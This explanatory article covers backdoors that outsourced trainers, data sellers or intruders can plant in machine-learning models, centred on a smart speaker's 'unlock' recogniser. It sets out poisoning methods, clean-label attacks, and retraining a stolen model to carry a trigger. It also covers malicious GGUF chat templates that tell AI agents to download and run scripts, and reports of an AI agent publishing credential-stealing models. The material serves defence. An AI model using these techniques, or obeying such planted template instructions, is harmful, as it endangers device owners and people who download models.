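# Backdoors planted in machine-learning models by outsourced developers, with the smart speaker as the main case

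## What a backdoor in a bought-in voice model is

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a secret signal. On every other input, the model works as its buyer expects. Security researchers call the signal the trigger and the model's response to it the payload. Some write "Trojan" instead of "backdoor". A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a phrase in a text or, for a voice-controlled device, a short sound.

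The problem arises mainly when one company trains a model and another sells the product that runs it. This arrangement is common because training is expensive. In *BadNets*, which introduced the attack, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019) point out that a large network can take weeks to train on many processors, so many users hand the job to a cloud service or adapt a model someone else has trained. Manufacturers also often train their voice recognisers on recordings from third parties, as Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *PBSM*.

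### Training and testing a model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect) sets the form of the calculation, and the weights determine the result. A model that recognises spoken commands takes a short recording, converted into numbers, and gives each possible command a score. The command with the highest score is the model's answer.

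To train a network, a program runs labelled examples through it, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes a rule for what "stop" sounds like, and such a rule is very hard to read from the finished weights. Fine-tuning is a cheaper form of training in which a developer takes weights from an earlier run and continues on a smaller set of examples for a new task. Whatever the earlier weights contained, good or bad, may carry over.

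A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers keep some labelled examples back and measure accuracy on those. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places this testing between training and deployment, when the model processes new real-world data. A test on held-out examples gives a good estimate of how often the model will be right on similar inputs, but no estimate for other kinds of input.

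### From microphone to action

A smart speaker is a chain of parts, and a bought-in model can sit at several points in it. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides the chain into voice capture, speech recognition and command execution. During capture, the microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, an amplifier boosts it, a filter removes frequencies above human hearing, and a converter turns the result into numbers.

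The next model is the wake-word detector, a small always-on model that listens for the word that starts the assistant. It runs on the device because constantly sending all audio from every device to a server would cost too much and put privacy at risk (Warden, 2018, *Speech Commands*). The detector has to be small and use little energy, and most of what reaches it is silence, background noise or unrelated speech. Even this step can involve several models. Apple describes a system in which an always-on detector, compressed to 4 bits per weight, passes likely matches to a larger and more precise checker. Further models then examine the whole utterance to filter out false alarms.

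Once awake, the device has to identify what the person wants. A command recogniser assigns a short recording to one of a fixed list of spoken commands, and it can be small enough to run on the device. Full speech recognition transcribes the whole sentence, often on a server, and another program interprets the text. *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (2026) describes an open-source assistant for autonomous racing cars that uses the transcript design. A language model matches the text to a predefined command, and the human operator has to confirm the command before it goes to the car.

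Speaker verification, the check on whose voice it is, protects less against strangers giving orders than many people would expect. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2017 that the Amazon Echo accepted "Alexa" from anyone who said it clearly, while Siri responded only to the person who had trained it. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) write in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* that voice assistants apply the voiceprint to the wake word, and say they knew of no device that applied it to the command that follows.

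The last link is the action, and the harm a payload can do depends heavily on what the rest of the product does with the model's answer. Amazon gives outside developers an interface for locking and unlocking doors by voice, and a maker can add a check at this point too. According to the lock maker Schlage (2023), Alexa asks for a spoken four-digit PIN before it unlocks the door, and three wrong attempts switch the feature off. On such a lock, a recogniser that falsely reports "unlock" gets an intruder only as far as the PIN prompt.

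### A recogniser with twelve outputs

A device maker might hire a contractor to train a command recogniser for a smart speaker. The model has 12 outputs, one of which is "unlock", and the contractor trains it on 100,000 recordings. For the acceptance test, the device maker runs the model on 10,000 recordings of its own, which the contractor never sees, and accepts it if it gets 95% of them right. The model passes. But the contractor, or one dishonest employee there, has arranged for the model to output "unlock" whenever somebody speaks while a short secret sound is playing, even if they say "stop".

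The sizes are realistic. Warden's public dataset contains 105,829 recordings of 35 words from 2,618 speakers, each recording a second long or less. Its standard test also has 12 outputs: ten command words, "unknown word" and "silence". Warden's baseline model scored 88.2% on that test in 2018. Cai and colleagues trained three recognisers on ten of the words, and these scored 94.7% to 95.6% before any tampering.

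Gu and colleagues put the situation in formal terms, which are worth having because they show exactly what the buyer controls. In slightly simplified notation, the user fixes the architecture and sends it to the trainer. The trainer returns weights W′. The user has a held-out set V and a threshold a, and accepts the model only if

accuracy(W′, V) ≥ a.

The threshold might come from a contract, knowledge of the task, or the score of a simpler model the user trained in-house. In the example, a is 0.95 and V is the set of 10,000 recordings.

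Now let W be the weights that an honest trainer would have returned. Let P(x) equal 1 if input x has the secret property (here, if the recording contains the sound) and 0 if it does not, and let l(x) be the answer the adversary wants for x. The adversary wants W′ to pass the test above, and also wants, for every x with P(x) = 1,

answer(W′, x) = l(x) ≠ answer(W, x).

In the example, l(x) is always "unlock". The "≠" excludes recordings in which somebody says "unlock", since the backdoor changes nothing there.

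In this threat model, a dishonest trainer may add examples to the training data, change the training settings, or even write the weights by hand. The user chose the architecture, however, so the trainer cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, and one set of weights must handle both the intended task and the trigger. The trainer also never sees the user's validation set, V, but this hardly restricts the trainer, because it is enough that the trigger is absent from V.

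Accuracy on V depends only on the model's answers to the recordings in V. If none of the 10,000 contains the secret sound, the score is the same however the model would respond to it, and raising the threshold to 99% would not help. If instead the sound turns up by accident in one recording in 100,000, the chance that V contains at least one such recording is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10%. Even then, the device maker would see one extra wrong answer in a test that allows 500.

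### Measuring a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the model gets right. The acceptance test estimates it, and a competent attacker barely changes it. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, planting a backdoor changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point every time, and by 0.64 points on average. With 10,000 recordings and a score near 95%, the standard error from sampling is only about 0.2 points, so a loss of 0.64 would stand out if the device maker knew what an honestly trained model would have scored. It usually does not know, because it has only one model and one acceptance threshold.

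The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. To compute it, Cai and colleagues take test recordings whose true label differs from the attacker's target, add the trigger to each, and count how many the model labels as the target. If the device maker's 10,000 recordings divide evenly among the 12 outputs, about 833 are genuine cases of "unlock" and are excluded, which leaves 9,167. If the model labels 9,000 of these as "unlock" once the sound is added, the attack success rate is about 98%. Including the genuine cases would give a model with no backdoor a score of about 8% for labeling them correctly. Only someone who knows the trigger can measure this rate, so the device maker cannot simply add it to the acceptance test.

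A false activation occurs when the payload appears even though nobody meant to use the trigger. Researchers report false activations less consistently than other measures. Cai and colleagues give clean accuracy, attack success rate and the results of a listening test with 20 volunteers, but no rate of false activation. False activations can be easy to avoid in work on images. Gu and colleagues used bright pixels in a corner that was dark in every ordinary picture of a handwritten digit, so no clean image could set off the backdoor. The sound in a kitchen with a television on has no similarly empty part in which to place a trigger.

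Even a rare accidental trigger would occur often across many speakers. Suppose a household gives 20 commands a day and one command in a million comes with a sound close enough to the trigger. A single speaker would unlock by accident about once in 137 years, but a million speakers would together do so 20 times a day. This would harm customers, and the attacker does not want their complaints to lead engineers to the model. An attacker therefore has reason to choose a sound that is rare in homes, which also keeps it out of the acceptance test.

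### Attacks and faults that resemble a backdoor

Attackers can also fool an honestly trained model with an adversarial example, which is an input they have altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. NIST classes this as evasion, an attack on a deployed model, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned training data has to influence both the training and the later input. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as similar to bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker has to search for a weakness that happens to exist, while someone who plants a backdoor can choose any trigger. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were prevented, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and treat them specially.

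Inaudible commands are further still from a backdoor, because the model in these attacks transcribes its input correctly. Zhang and colleagues shifted spoken commands up to ultrasonic frequencies, above 20 kHz, and played them near the device. A microphone circuit is slightly nonlinear, so its output contains a small term proportional to the square of its input. The strength of the ultrasonic wave follows the pattern of the speech, so squaring the wave produces, among other things, a copy of the speech at its original frequencies. A filter then removes the ultrasound and leaves the speech, and the recogniser receives what is effectively a spoken command. The attack worked on seven speech recognition systems across 16 kinds of device, including the Amazon Echo.

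Later work removed some of the practical limits. Xia and colleagues used frequencies between 16 and 22 kHz, which ordinary loudspeakers can play, so a web page open on a computer could send a silent command to a phone, which then opened a smart lock. The devices they found vulnerable include an early Echo Dot and two versions of Google Home. (The "Trojan" in their title refers to the hidden audio; the models had no backdoor.) Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, sent commands through solid surfaces and activated assistants on six smartphones more than 89.8% of the time. They also built a defence that disrupts such commands with an ultrasonic signal, and it blocked over 98% of inaudible attacks.

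One way to tell these cases from a backdoor is to imagine replacing the model with an honestly trained one and playing the same sound again. An inaudible command would still work, because the weakness is in the microphone, but the secret sound in the example would no longer do anything. Inaudibility alone is little help in telling them apart, because researchers have also used ultrasonic pulses as backdoor triggers. A trigger can also be an ordinary audible noise, which a defence that looks only for ultrasound would miss.

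Bought-in models can also carry malicious code in their files, a danger that needs different remedies. Some of the file formats developers use to store and share models can hold program instructions as well as weights. The best-known is Python's pickle format. *PickleBall* (2025) describes how a pickle file can import and call arbitrary Python functions while a program is loading it, a danger that security researchers have publicised since 2011. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example in which loading the model deletes the developer's files, and lists several other formats with similar flaws. The threat is still current, and *DITTO* (2026), a scanner for such files, assumes that an attacker publishes a malicious model on a public hub and waits for somebody to load it.

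Malicious code in a model file runs on whichever machine loads the file, as soon as it loads, and needs no sound or speech to trigger it. In the example, the victim might be an engineer's workstation at the device maker. A restricted loader, which permits only functions on an approved list, can stop this code. A backdoor in the weights would pass through the same loader because it consists only of numbers that belong in the file. NIST likewise says that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding a poisoned model requires new methods.

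Finally, models make ordinary mistakes. Apple notes that its assistant can wake up when the owner says "seriously" or when somebody else says "cereal". The recogniser in the example may get 500 of the 10,000 test recordings wrong and still pass. If those errors are spread evenly, about 40 of them will be other sounds reported as "unlock". One unexplained "unlock" in a customer's home is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. A particular sound that turns nearly any speech into "unlock" would be much stronger evidence, though a model with no backdoor planted in it might have picked up such a quirk from its data by accident. NIST cites research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the training data.

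## Where a device maker's supply chain can be compromised

The dishonest contractor in the example is only one of several people who could have planted the backdoor. Few contractors make a voice model entirely on their own. A contractor may buy recordings from one company, download a base model from a public website, rent computers from a cloud provider and shrink the trained model with a chip maker's tools. An honest contractor can therefore deliver a backdoored model without knowing it.

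Some suppliers sell voice models almost ready-made. Picovoice, for instance, lets a developer type in a phrase and download a wake-word detector for it, so the buyer never handles a recording. Espressif, which makes chips for low-cost connected devices, trains detectors for customers' own phrases and supplies the software that runs them. Companies that own recordings may also outsource the training. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* that some companies hand sensitive speech datasets to outside training platforms to cut costs, though they name none.

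### From recordings to a finished product

The table covers the stages of the example's command recogniser, from the first recordings to the updates it receives in customers' homes. In a small project, one company may handle several of these stages.

| Step | Who has access | What they could change | What the device maker can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and labelling | Speakers, labelling staff, data sellers | Recordings and their labels | A description of the dataset, sometimes the recordings |
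| Base model | Whoever trained or re-uploaded it, and the site that hosts it | Weights, and any code or settings in the file | A name and version, if the contractor gives them |
| Contractor's training | The contractor's engineers, its cloud provider, intruders at either | Data, training program, weights | The finished model and its test scores |
| Conversion for the chip | Whoever runs the conversion, and the authors of the tool | Stored weights, compiled program | The converted file, which it can test again |
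| Software kit | The kit's supplier | How sound reaches the model and what happens to the answer | Often only compiled code and a manual |
| Firmware | The device maker's engineers, its build servers, the factory | Any software in the product | In principle everything except the suppliers' compiled parts |
| Updates | All of the above, for as long as the product has support | The whole model, after it has passed the acceptance test | A new file |

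People who record or label speech may be able to plant a backdoor even though they have little power over the project. A worker who supplies 200 of the 100,000 recordings controls 0.2% of the training data. Yao and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter only a public dataset, not the training program or the finished weights, and their backdoors still work when a small share of the data is poisoned.

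The device maker could ask for the recordings and listen to them. At a second each, 100,000 recordings last about 28 hours, so one employee could get through them in a working week. This might expose a crude trigger, such as a repeated shrill noise, but would probably miss the one that Yao and colleagues designed, which slightly changes the rhythm of the speech. The device maker also cannot tell from the recordings whether the contractor trained the model on them or on others.

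Public datasets have a further weakness if their files sit on many separate websites. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a tactic that the security researcher Will Pearce presented in 2023. An attacker waits until a web address that hosts part of a dataset expires, buys the address, and serves altered files to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The paper is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020.

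A base model can contain a backdoor that survives the contractor's own training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) trained language models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was present, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The attack sometimes worked even when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned. It worked less well on the smaller models, the smallest of which had 0.6 billion weights, so the result may not apply to a command recogniser, which is far smaller. The result is more worrying for contractors who adapt a large speech foundation model.

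A model can still be compromised after its first training. A contractor might download a poisoned dataset from a stranger, or a poisoned checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Microsoft, examines the later training that turns a language model into a coding agent. It describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

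A base model's name doesn't reliably show who made it. With PoisonGPT, researchers showed that a tampered model could be passed off under a name resembling a trusted publisher's. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites work on backdoored adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people add to a base model. These adapters spread when users merge them into other models and upload the results. After a few rounds of merging, even a careful contractor may be unable to tell who trained each part of a model.

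An attacker at the contractor's premises could be an employee or someone who has broken in. Most of the insider cases that Reese and colleagues list are alleged thefts of code or trade secrets from companies including Tesla and Google. These cases show that insiders have access, but not that any of them wanted to alter a model. The closest case is at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, where an intern allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing code. Few details are public, and nobody has described the result as a backdoor.

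Attackers can also get in through rented computers. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz broke into an AI platform run by SAP and reached customers' private files, then found similar weaknesses at Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Wiz reported the SAP flaws to the company, but an intruder with the same access could have altered models through no fault of the customers who owned them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, mentions that AI agents hacked Hugging Face itself earlier in 2026.

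*AI Integrity* (2026) warns of model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the real one, so the attacker may not need to interfere with the real model's training. The proposed defence is a checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anybody alters the file. If the contractor sends the checksum by a separate route, the device maker can confirm that it received the file the contractor meant to send. A checksum doesn't protect against a dishonest contractor, who can supply a valid one for a backdoored file.

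To fit a model on a small chip, engineers store its weights with fewer bits and often compile it into a program for that chip. The converted file has a different checksum from the approved original, so only someone who can repeat the conversion exactly can confirm that it came from that original. The device maker should also run its acceptance test on the converted file, because conversion can change the model's accuracy and some backdoors become active only after conversion.

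The software kit is easy to overlook because it contains no training data and perhaps no model. It cleans up the sound, passes it to the recogniser and sets the score required before the product acts. A kit that lowered the required score for "unlock" whenever it detected a certain tone could open the door much as a backdoor in the model would, and inspecting the recogniser's weights would not reveal it.

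Updates may be the weakest point, mainly because a device maker is likely to test them less thoroughly than the launch version. For example, when the contractor sends a file two years on that "improves accuracy in noisy rooms", a junior engineer might check only that the model still scores 95%. Updates also let an attacker who joins the contractor after the launch reach every speaker already sold.

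### Why connected devices are a hard case

Companies that make connected devices are often small, or large but new to machine learning. A maker of door locks that wants to add voice control may have no speech recordings and nobody who has trained a model. In the example, the device maker at least has 10,000 recordings of its own. A smaller company might have to use the contractor's test recordings, and then it could not fully trust even the model's measured accuracy on clean inputs. TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models for a similar reason. Many organisations get models from vendors or public sites and can see little or nothing of how they were trained, according to Reese and colleagues.

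A voice device also takes input from anybody within earshot. An attacker usually needs some way to send data to a company's internal software to trigger a backdoor in it, whereas a speaker in a living room picks up sound from the television, visitors and perhaps somebody shouting from outside. The recogniser in the example runs only after the wake word, but an attacker can include the wake word in the audio, and some speakers accept it in any voice.

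The wake-word detector is itself a target because it listens all the time. A backdoor could make it falsely report the wake word when it hears a secret sound, so that the device starts sending a household's conversation to a server. That server normally belongs to the device maker or its cloud provider, so the attacker would also need access to it to hear anything. A false "unlock" is more useful to most attackers.

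Speakers of the same model usually run the same weights, so one trigger works on all of them. If an online video containing the wake word, a harmless command and the trigger played near 2% of a million speakers, up to 20,000 doors could unlock at once. A burglar would gain little without knowing which doors, but the incident would be a disaster for the device maker. Shared weights also help the defender, because anyone who finds the backdoor in one speaker has found it in all of them, and a single update can replace the weights everywhere.

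However, someone has to produce that update. A lock or speaker may stay in a home for ten years, longer than many contractors stay in business and longer than some device makers support a product. If a backdoor is discovered in year eight, there may be nobody left who has the training data or can build a replacement.

### What attackers have done so far

No confirmed case of a trained-in backdoor being used in a real attack is publicly known, in a voice device or any other product. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Tests of models from public repositories with TrojAI's detection methods also found no coordinated attack on widely used AI systems. However, those methods work much less well on large models, so they could have missed some backdoors.

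Attackers have poisoned training data in practice. Reese and colleagues mention campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers gradually shifted what the filter classified as spam. This made the filter less effective in general, but did not plant a backdoor that responds to a secret signal.

Most malicious models that investigators find on public sites carry ordinary malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. All five held language models in GGUF, a popular file format for running them on a personal computer. Besides the weights, a GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that formats the conversation before it reaches the model.

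Two of the five models came from one account and contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the program sat after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the usual software doesn't read, and that antivirus tools missed it. The account uploaded the files on November 22 and 24 but didn't change their chat templates until November 26. From then on, each model began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user ran it. A buyer who checked the templates on the first day and later downloaded the newest version would have received the malicious templates despite the check. Updates expose a device maker to the same risk.

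The other three, from a second account, come closer to a backdoor. Their template inserted false instructions whenever the user's message contained a phrase such as "What is", to try to get an AI agent to download and run a script. As in a trained-in backdoor, a secret condition triggers the harmful behaviour, but here the condition is written in readable text beside the weights, and replacing the template with a clean one removes it. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that in a trained-in backdoor, the model itself has learned the conditional instruction.

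The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement. Faisal points out that the counter records downloads, not people, and a download did no harm by itself. The count reached 2,807 before Hugging Face disabled the repositories. Cornelißen (2026) found in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Ollama, another distribution site, still offered a copy of one of the files on November 29, with the same checksum as the malicious original.

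Estimates depend heavily on what people look for, and some are far higher than five in 3.27 million. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models and flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them (roughly 1.3%). A suspicious file is not necessarily malicious, so the true share of malicious models is probably much lower. Neither figure covers backdoors trained into a model, which file scanners do not look for.

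Malware that steals credentials could lead to a backdoored speaker. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes models, published by an AI agent in November, that steal passwords and access keys from anyone who loads them. The agent was the first victim, and the security company JFrog found no others. If an engineer at the contractor had loaded one of these models, the thief might have obtained the keys to the storage where the contractor keeps finished models, and could then have replaced one with a backdoored version.

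One plausible reason no trained-in backdoor has come to light is that attackers have had little need for them. Ordinary malware works as soon as somebody runs it, whereas a backdoor in a speaker works only after the product has shipped and somebody has played the right sound near it. Another is that victims would struggle to recognise an attack. If a burglar used the secret sound in the example, the speaker would log an "unlock" command at ten past two in the afternoon, just as it would if a family member had asked.

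## Inserting a backdoor through the training data

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to add examples of it to the training data and leave the training program unchanged. In the running example, the contractor copies 1,000 recordings of words other than "unlock", mixes the secret sound into each copy, and labels every copy "unlock". The originals stay in the dataset with their correct labels. The contractor then trains the recogniser on all 101,000 recordings. The poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples altered to teach the backdoor, is just under 1%.

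Keeping the original recordings helps the attacker. Each poisoned copy has the same person saying the same word in the same room as its original, and differs only in the added sound. Since one is labelled "stop" and the other "unlock", training teaches the model to rely on the sound to tell them apart. The copies cover many words and voices, so the model also learns to follow the sound regardless of the word or speaker.

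### Why one network can learn both tasks

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Let n be the number of clean recordings and m the number of poisoned ones. Let x be a recording, y its correct label and t the secret sound. The program looks for weights W that make this total small:

L(W) = (1/n) Σ loss(W; xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · (1/m) Σ loss(W; xⱼ + t, "unlock")

The first term is the average loss on clean recordings, the second is the average loss on triggered ones, and λ sets how much the second counts. If the contractor mixes the poisoned copies into the data, λ equals m/n, or 0.01. A contractor who controls the training program can also raise λ directly, whereas a dishonest data seller can raise it only by supplying more poisoned copies.

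A weight of 0.01 on the poisoned copies can be enough to teach the model the backdoor, because the usual loss for a classifier grows quickly when the model is confident and wrong. If the model gives the labelled command a probability p, the loss is −ln p. A recogniser that gives the right command a probability of 90% on a typical clean recording has a loss of about 0.11. If it ignores the secret sound and gives "unlock" a probability of only 0.1% on the poisoned copies, the loss on each copy is about 6.9, which still adds 0.069 to the total when weighted by 0.01. Training can remove nearly all of that by making the model respond to the sound with "unlock".

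The two terms conflict very little, because no clean recording contains the sound. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that does the intended task and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the first network whenever the second detects the trigger. The trainer cannot deliver such a pair, because the buyer fixed the architecture. But most networks have more weights than their task needs, and training can form a small detector inside the existing layers. A fixed sound is also much easier to detect than a word spoken by thousands of people.

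The mathematics of training suggests that light poisoning should do little damage to clean accuracy. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) write the objective as (1 − ε) times the clean loss plus ε times the poison loss, where ε is the poisoning rate. The best weights for clean data minimize the clean loss, so a small step in any direction hardly raises it. If the loss is smooth there, poisoning moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε but raises the clean loss only in proportion to ε², so cutting the poisoning rate tenfold cuts that increase about a hundredfold.

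This is only a rough guide. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage scaled as a non-integer power of ε, and they did not measure backdoors. Their theorem also assumes a single locally best setting of the weights. A network with spare capacity usually has many settings that do about equally well on clean data, and training can settle on one that also fits the poisoned examples.

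### Digits and street signs

Gu and colleagues first tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a small network that classified 99.5% of clean images correctly. They added triggered copies to the training data, much as the contractor does in the example, and trained 90 networks, one for each way of turning one digit into another. Their error rates on clean images were between 0.45% and 0.67%, at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the network without a backdoor. On triggered images, they failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. Gu and colleagues also trained a network to read every triggered digit as the next one up, and it failed on 0.56% of triggered images.

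Raising the share of poisoned examples in the training set from 10% to 33% and then 50% made the trigger more reliable but increased the error on clean inputs. A share of 10% was enough for the backdoor to work. In some cases training converged only after its settings were changed, which a contractor can easily do but a data seller cannot.

Street signs are harder because they appear at different sizes and angles. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 photographs of American signs and a network that locates each sign and sorts it into one of three classes. Their triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

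| Sticker used as the trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of marked stop signs. Average clean accuracy barely changed for two of the stickers, but accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the attacker's chosen class, fell by between 3.6 and 12 points. Because an overall score hides such a loss, the device maker in the running example should check accuracy on its 833 or so "unlock" recordings separately. A drop of five points there would be well outside sampling error, but the device maker would still need to know how a model without a backdoor scores.

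Gu and colleagues then put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This one photograph shows that the trigger can work outside a dataset, but it is little evidence of how reliably the trigger would work from a moving car in the rain.

The researchers also looked inside the networks. In the digit recognisers, some of the filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. In the sign recogniser, three groups of neurons (the small units that make up a layer) were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker did not affect the others. These groups were in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that extract visual features. This is consistent with a small detector hidden inside an ordinary network.

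### Changing a finished model without its data

An intruder who steals a finished model can plant a backdoor in it even without the recordings used to train it, as *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed. The researchers first searched for a pattern that strongly excited a chosen neuron inside the model, and used it as the trigger. Then, for each possible answer, they searched for an input that the model assigned to that answer with high confidence. These inputs often looked nothing like real examples, but they could replace the missing training data. Finally, the researchers retrained the model's later layers on these inputs, with and without the trigger.

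They did this to five models, which recognised faces, spoken digits, people's ages and the attitude of a sentence, and steered a simulated car. The speech model is the closest to the recogniser in the example. When a burst of noise filled a tenth of the recording, the model returned the attacker's chosen digit 96.3% of the time. It still got 96.8% of clean recordings right, 2.3 points fewer than before. A burst half as long worked 82.8% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by 7 points. Cai and colleagues, who controlled the training data, lost an average of 0.64 points, so working without the data reduces accuracy more.

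The attacker also has less choice of trigger. Liu and colleagues could choose the trigger's position and shape but had to compute its contents from the model. An arbitrary logo worked badly because it activated many neurons slightly and none strongly, so making the model respond to it also disturbed the model's normal behaviour.

Backdooring the speech model took about seven hours on a laptop, nearly all of it spent reconstructing data. The face recogniser took more than three and a half days. Someone who broke into the contractor's storage could therefore have a backdoored replacement for the speech model ready overnight, even if the recordings were locked away.

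A tampered model can even attract a buyer by scoring higher than the original. When Liu and colleagues included a public test set in the retraining, a well-known image model scored 2.7 points higher on that set than it had before. The device maker can avoid being misled by such a score if it tests the model on its own private recordings, but this doesn't protect it from the backdoor.

### What survives retraining

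A contractor who starts from someone else's base model usually keeps its early layers, which extract general features, and retrains the later ones for the new task. To test whether a backdoor survives this retraining, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American signs, kept its convolutional layers and trained the remaining three layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs, which fall into five classes rather than the three used for American signs. For comparison, they did the same with an American network that had no backdoor.

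The retrained network got 74.9% of clean Swedish signs right, slightly more than the network without the backdoor. With the sticker present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%. The sticker also lowered the accuracy of the network without the backdoor by 2.5 points because it covered part of the sign, so the backdoor doesn't account for all of the 13.3-point drop. The neurons that had been active on American signs only when the sticker was present also responded to it on Swedish signs.

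Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor before passing on the American network. They multiplied the incoming weights and biases of those neurons by a factor k, which made the neurons respond more strongly to the sticker.

| Base model for the Swedish network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored, k = 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
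| Backdoored, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

At k = 10, the backdoored model is only 1.4 points less accurate on clean signs than the honest model, and the sticker lowers its accuracy by about 19 points more than it lowers the honest model's. At k = 100, the model is so inaccurate on clean signs that the buyer would probably reject it.

Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when they retrained the last two layers of their age recogniser to tell men from women. The retrained model was 76.2% accurate on clean photographs, close to the 76.7% of the model without a backdoor, but only 56.0% accurate on photographs with the trigger. Guessing would score about 50% on an even mix of men and women, so the trigger removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

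In both experiments the backdoor still caused errors, but the attacker could no longer choose the answer because the new task had different labels. A speaker that inherited a backdoor this way would be more likely to mishear commands than to unlock the door. Some attacks do better. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) reports an attack success rate of 38.15% after retraining on a flower dataset, with clean accuracy only 0.14 points below that of the model without the backdoor. Language models can keep an exact payload, probably because they still write text after retraining and the attacker's command still means the same thing. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu and colleagues, the largest command-line agent kept its payload through three further stages of clean training.

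### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who listens to the contractor's dataset might notice a recording of "stop" labeled "unlock". Clean-label poisoning avoids this by leaving every label correct. The attacker adds the secret sound only to genuine recordings of "unlock". The trained model should then classify "stop" as "unlock" when the sound is present, even though no training example combined "stop" with the sound.

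Simply adding a trigger sound to correctly labelled recordings of "unlock" fails to plant the backdoor. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) explains that if the model can classify the poisoned examples from their ordinary features, it is likely to ignore the trigger. A clear recording of "unlock" already has a loss near zero, so learning the trigger sound would barely reduce it. The attacker therefore alters the poisoned recordings slightly, so that a person still hears "unlock" but the model has difficulty recognising the word. The trigger sound is then the easiest remaining clue. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024) applies the idea to systems that interpret spoken requests, also combining a trigger with an adversarial change to the audio.

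Clean-label attacks are usually weaker. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), they generally need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often, though *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes some that succeed at very small poisoning rates. The attacker is also limited to poisoning genuine recordings of "unlock". If the 100,000 recordings divide evenly among the 12 outputs, there are only about 8,300 of these, so the poisoning rate cannot exceed 8.3%.

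A dishonest contractor has little reason to accept these limits, since it writes the labels and the device maker may never see the recordings. The method suits an outsider who can slip examples into a dataset but does not control the rest of the training, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes. In the example, that outsider could be a person paid to record 200 commands at home.

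Listening for an odd sound may not be enough either. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes attacks on images and text in which the trigger never appears in the training data. In the image attack, the attacker subtly alters correctly labelled pictures until the network's internal representation of them resembles that of pictures containing the trigger. A model trained on the altered pictures then responds to the trigger itself.

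### How little poison is enough

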